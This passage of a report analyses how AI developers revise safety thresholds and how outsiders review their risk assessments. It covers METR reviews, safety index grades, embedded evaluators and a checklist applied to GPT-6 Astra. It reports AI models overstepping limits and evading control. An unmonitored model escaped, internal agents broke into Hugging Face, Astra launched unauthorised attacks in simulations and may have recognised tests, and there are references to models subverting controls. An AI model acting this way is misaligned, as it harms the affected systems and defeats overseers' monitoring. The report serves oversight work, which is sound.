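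The early roadmap goals were not a close substitute. By April 2, Anthropic had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. This work may be useful, but meeting these goals shows only that it was done. A goal such as "outside testers fail to get weapons advice in 1,000 hours of trying" would measure how well the safeguards prevent misuse.

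Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this adds no commitment because any company can do that. Version 3.2 added a check on the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

Even a clarification can make a threshold harder to reach. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the phrase about compressing two years of AI progress into one could mean either twice as much overall progress or twice as much output from each researcher. Version 3.1 specified overall progress, which is harder to double. According to version 3.1, neither of its main edits significantly changed the policy. That may be true of what Anthropic had always intended, but the change was significant for anyone who had taken the threshold to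 mean output per researcher.

### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". Its public log doesn't include either the old or new wording, so readers have to consult the redline.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. The current threshold, CB-2, concerns a model that could replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team. It is stricter in that the team no longer has to belong to a state, but looser in that a model can greatly speed up a team's work without being able to replace its best scientist, and so without meeting the threshold.

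That second difference mattered two weeks after the rewording, when Anthropic published its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on June 9. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. If the threshold had been based on substantial help, the same finding might well have counted as crossing it.

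This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the model. "Substantial" help is vague, and a good search engine might provide it to some teams. Replacing a specialist is a more precise test and perhaps a better guide to whether a team could create something new. But Anthropic probably began testing Mythos 5 before May 26, since it published the results only 14 days later. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by saying how the model would have done under the previous wording.

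### The rewrite OpenAI announced

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios noted that most of the existing framework dates from 2023. OpenAI said the new version would combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release, but did not say when it would be published.

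OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by the start of December, three and a half months later. Its November 18 account describes how it now works, but such a description is easier to change than a framework, and outsiders can't learn from it what result would stop the next model.

The Hugging Face breach exposed a weakness that the new version needs to fix. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. When monitoring depends on an estimate of a model's ability, a low estimate removes the monitoring that might have corrected it. A better rule would be to monitor every large training run that uses tools, and to relax this only when there is good evidence that the model is weak. OpenAI has moved in that direction by requiring monitoring for all such runs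 with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI has released Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, both of which it rates Critical, under a framework it considers out of date. The people writing the new thresholds know how both models performed and that customers already use them, so they would find it awkward to write a rule that either model fails.

### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

Several revisions fit this objection, including the two Anthropic changes in 2026 and version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 14, 2025. ASL-3 security had previously made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working secretly for a foreign government. Version 2.2 widened this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

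Close dates are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a company releases a major model every 60 days and revises its policy on eight randomly chosen dates. Each revision has a 14 in 60 chance of falling in the two weeks before a release, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (46/60)⁸ ≈ 88%

Developers also have an innocent reason to revise a threshold when a model approaches it, because that is when they discover that the wording is unclear. They don't need an exact definition of a word like "substantial" while every model is far below the threshold.

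In September 2026, OpenAI judged Astra against the Critical cyber threshold it had published in April 2025, with the wording almost unchanged, and concluded that the model had reached it. This conclusion was to OpenAI's disadvantage, so the case is a good counterexample to the claim that the company always moves a threshold when a model is about to reach it. However, OpenAI kept to the threshold more closely than to the rule attached to it, since it still had no published safeguard standard for Critical models.

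Developers have both tightened and loosened their frameworks. They have added categories, reports, reviewers and lower warning levels. The changes that loosened frameworks more often removed something that could have delayed a particular release, such as a threshold, a security requirement or a promise to pause. That pattern is worrying even if each change was defensible.

Developers argue that early thresholds were ambiguous because nobody had tried to use them. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, although its policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. If a company had to follow every detail of its first policy, it could end up running worse tests.

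The other reply is that a promise is worthless if one company can't keep it on its own. Anthropic used this argument to justify its rewrite, and OpenAI now makes a similar one. InfoCom reported on December 1, 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that companies taking more precautions would not fall behind. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved.

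Shared limits would address the problem of competition, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them. The limits would also depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach a limit.

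The argument about competition is convincing for a long pause, during which a company could lose its place among the leaders, but much less so for commitments that take little effort, such as publishing old and new test results together. Even a promise that is hard to keep, and that the company may break, has some value, because breaking a clear promise publicly alerts regulators, customers and staff, who may never notice if the company merely decides not to follow its own recommendation.

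### Telling learning from loosening

Three questions help to judge whether a developer changed its risk categories because of something it learned or is only using that as an excuse. Did it make the change before it knew the results that the change would affect? Does it still run the old test? Did the change remove any required safeguard?

| Change | Before the results? | Old test still in use? | Required safeguard lost? |
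|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, 2025 | Probably, as it had reported no model at High | Not under the framework | Yes, a High rating no longer blocks release |
| Anthropic narrows ASL-3 security, 2025 | Probably not | Doesn't apply | Yes, protection against some insiders |
| Anthropic replaces its ASL commitments, 2026 | No, Opus 4.6 was already hard to clear | Partly, through Risk Reports | Yes, the pledge to pause |
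| Google adds TCLs, 2026 | Unclear | Yes, the CCLs remain | None announced |
| Anthropic rewords its novel-weapons threshold, 2026 | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, if Mythos 5 would have crossed the old one |

The third check matters most, because a change that removes no protection does little harm even if its timing is suspicious. A developer can fail this check in good faith, since a safeguard may be useless or so expensive that the money would do more good elsewhere. But the developer should then say openly that it is lowering a requirement and explain why, instead of calling the change a clarification.

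The persuasion case shows why the checks work better together. OpenAI probably passed the first check, so it doesn't seem to have dropped the category to get a particular model released. But it stopped rating persuasion under the framework and removed the rule that could have blocked a release, so a later rise in persuasiveness would not trigger any response.

Developers could make the second check routine by applying both the old and new thresholds to the next two major models. Suppose the old threshold is 60% on some test, the new one is 75%, and a model scores 68%. The model passes under the new threshold but would have needed stronger safeguards under the old one. Readers would miss this if the developer published only the new result. Publishing both would let them ask whether the reason for the change is good enough.

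Developers could also apply a looser threshold only to models whose testing begins after they publish it. This would occasionally hold a model to a threshold that its developer already considers mistaken. The developer could make an exception in those cases, provided it announced the exception before the release and named the model that benefited. Stricter thresholds should take effect at once, since a company has little reason to tighten a threshold to help its own model pass.

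## Checking a developer's assessment from outside

Regulators, customers and journalists often have to judge a safety assessment they didn't make. How much of it they can check depends largely on what the developer lets them see.

### Five ways to check

| Check | What the reviewer gets | What it can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the system card | Published results | Missing tests, small samples, conclusions that don't follow | Whether the results are complete |
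| Testing the released model | The same product as any customer | Safeguards that fail in ordinary use | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Testing before release | Early access, sometimes with safeguards off | Dangerous behaviour while the developer can still act | How the developer trains the model or uses it internally |
| Reviewing internal evidence | Unpublished documents and answers from staff | Weak arguments, and redactions that matter | Problems the developer didn't record or share |
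| Working inside the company | Training records, internal tools and colleagues | Problems nobody outside knew to ask about | Anything the agreement puts off limits |

Anyone can do the first two, but the others usually need the developer's consent. They are also harder for other people to repeat, so the public has to trust the reviewer.

A reviewer's access affects what a result means. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but its filters block 95% of the successful answers. A reviewer who has only the filtered product will measure a success rate of 3%. That is a fair measure of the product, but someone who stole the model and ran it without the filters could complete 60% of the tasks.

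Outside testers can also find what the developer's tests missed. In AISI's simulations, for instance, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks that OpenAI's hacking test had not revealed.

### Reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer who has both can tell the public whether the redacted passages matter without revealing what they say.

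In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed but thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

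The small sample probably matters more than the miscount. If 20 people answer a survey and none says yes, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 14%. If one of the 20 left the question blank, the limit rises only to 15%. But the miscount suggests that nobody checked the figures carefully.

METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company that automated its research might not disclose it.

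METR published this review on May 8, more than two months after the report and too late to influence the original release. The review could still improve the report, and METR expected Anthropic to revise it. METR reviewed both the original and the expected revision, and advised readers to use the review of the original. This is good practice, because a corrected report no longer shows what evidence the company first thought was good enough.

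METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same model, was more favourable. METR found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places.

Outside review is still partly at Anthropic's discretion. Version 3.0 of its policy promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons but needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

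Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR said the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Joint studies like this are especially useful because a review of one company can't show whether its practices are unusually weak.

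### Safety ratings

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public material and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | B- |
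| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F | D- |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute has changed its indicators since then, so small differences between the years mean little.

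The letter grades can also mislead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C even though their scores differ by 0.27, and OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02. If the six areas counted equally, three of the seven reviewers could have closed that gap by each raising OpenAI's grade in one area by one step, such as from C to C+. However, the Future of Life Institute says reviewers can choose their own weights. It also says their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

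The 2026 AI Safety Index mostly measures policies and disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. A company that publishes its failures may score better than one that hides them. This is a good incentive to disclose failures, but it makes the index a poor guide to which model is safest.

The reviewers' advice can be more useful than their grades. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad range of tests, but advised it to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. The institute published the index in July, the same month OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face.

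SaferAI also rates companies' risk management. It published ratings in July 2025, the same month as the Future of Life Institute's earlier index, according to the institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025).

### Who finds the lapses

| Lapse | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|
| Anthropic finished tests three days late and left out some basic elicitation, 2024 | Anthropic |
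| OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, 2025 | OpenAI, after the GPT-4o update went wrong |
| Grok produced sexual images of real people, 2026 | Users and outside researchers |
| Anthropic miscounted a survey response, 2026 | METR |

Outsiders could hardly have discovered that Anthropic ran tests late, because they didn't know the test dates. Self-reporting is sometimes the only way the public learns of a lapse, but a company can choose what to admit and how serious to make it sound. Anthropic concluded that all its 2024 lapses posed minimal risk, and no outsider had the evidence to check this.

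Comparing the lapses a company finds with those outside reviewers find can give a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. Suppose the company finds 10 lapses, the reviewers find 8, and 2 appear on both lists. The company found 2 of the reviewers' 8, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all lapses, its 10 imply a total of about 40. The two lists contain 16 different lapses, so about 24 would remain undiscovered. This estimate works only if the searches are independent and every lapse is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Even so, if the lists hardly overlap, both the company and the reviewers are probably missing many lapses.

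Employees can reveal problems that neither official reports nor outside tests show. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded policy for reporting violations, which lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

OpenAI fired three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, outside reviewers will learn very little from them, whichever account of the firings is right.

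### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Otherwise, Anthropic's employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

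OpenAI announced four outside assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitors. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, which sounds more like contract work than an audit.

The published terms differ considerably:

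| Evaluator | Team and task | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, examining risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, checking whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
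| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic's arrangement is much closer to the September pledges than OpenAI's. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The agreement would also have stopped Transluce from publishing results about the research model most involved in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release that model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public won't.

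Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Assessors could miss an important warning because of these limits. For example, an assessor who could talk only to approved staff might never have met the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May.

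OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The pilots are still worthwhile. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will examine specific claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One clear counterexample would disprove that claim.

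Time can limit a review as much as access does. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

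### Can a reviewer be independent?

A developer can influence a review by choosing the reviewer, paying for the work or limiting what the reviewer sees.

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can bias the result even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one would miss it. A developer that could predict who would miss the flaw, and chose that reviewer, would get a report that omits it most of the time.

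Reviewers paid by a developer have a reason to avoid offending it. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's money, but it would still have a commercial reason to keep its partner happy. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties. Transluce isn't taking payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

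Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees.

METR's criticism of the February Risk Report is some evidence that these ties don't stop it from finding fault. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. But a bank can't remove examiners because it dislikes their report, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement.

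Limits on a reviewer's access do less damage if the reviewer can describe them publicly. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

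It might be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for someone else to choose the reviewers. Developers then couldn't reward a lenient reviewer with more work.

### Who can require a check

The EU AI Act as passed allows the European Commission to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can request access to the model and fine a provider that refuses. The Commission therefore doesn't need a provider's invitation to check a model, but it needs enough skilled staff to use these powers.

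Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit, like a yearly framework review, can easily miss a rapid change in what models can do.

Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its new assessments support that promise (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But a company can meet such a promise with a narrow review whose terms it sets.

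### Ten questions to ask

The table applies ten questions to GPT-6 Astra, using its system card, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and AISI's results.

| Question | Answer for Astra |
|---|---|
| 1. Did people test the version that users get? | Not always. AISI tested an earlier version without the standard safeguards |
| 2. Did it have the same modalities, tools and memory? | OpenAI tested pictures and tools, but it is unclear whether it tested long-term memory |
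| 3. Did the developer set the thresholds before it saw the results? | Yes for cyberattacks. Several biological thresholds are provisional |
| 4. Can readers compare the scores with the pass marks? | Yes for biology. The Critical cyber rating depends more on judgement |
| 5. Did testers bring out the model's full ability? | Not entirely, because it refused some laboratory questions |
| 6. Were there enough questions or runs? | Enough for a rough answer. A score of 63% on 60 questions is compatible with anything from about 51% to 74% |
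| 7. Could the model have memorised the answers or recognised the test? | OpenAI wrote new cyber questions to avoid memorised answers, but Astra may have recognised simulations |
| 8. Did testers attack all the safeguards together? | Unclear. The 91.5% refusal rate covers only one layer |
| 9. Did outsiders check the results, and on what terms? | Yes, AISI did, and it found behaviour that OpenAI's test had missed |
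| 10. Did the developer say what would reopen the decision? | Only in general terms, with no expiry date |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because one gap can matter more than several good results. Which gap matters most depends on how someone plans to use the model. A company that wants Astra to work for weeks from notes the model has stored should start with question 2 and ask OpenAI for results from tests that lasted as long and used the same kind of memory.
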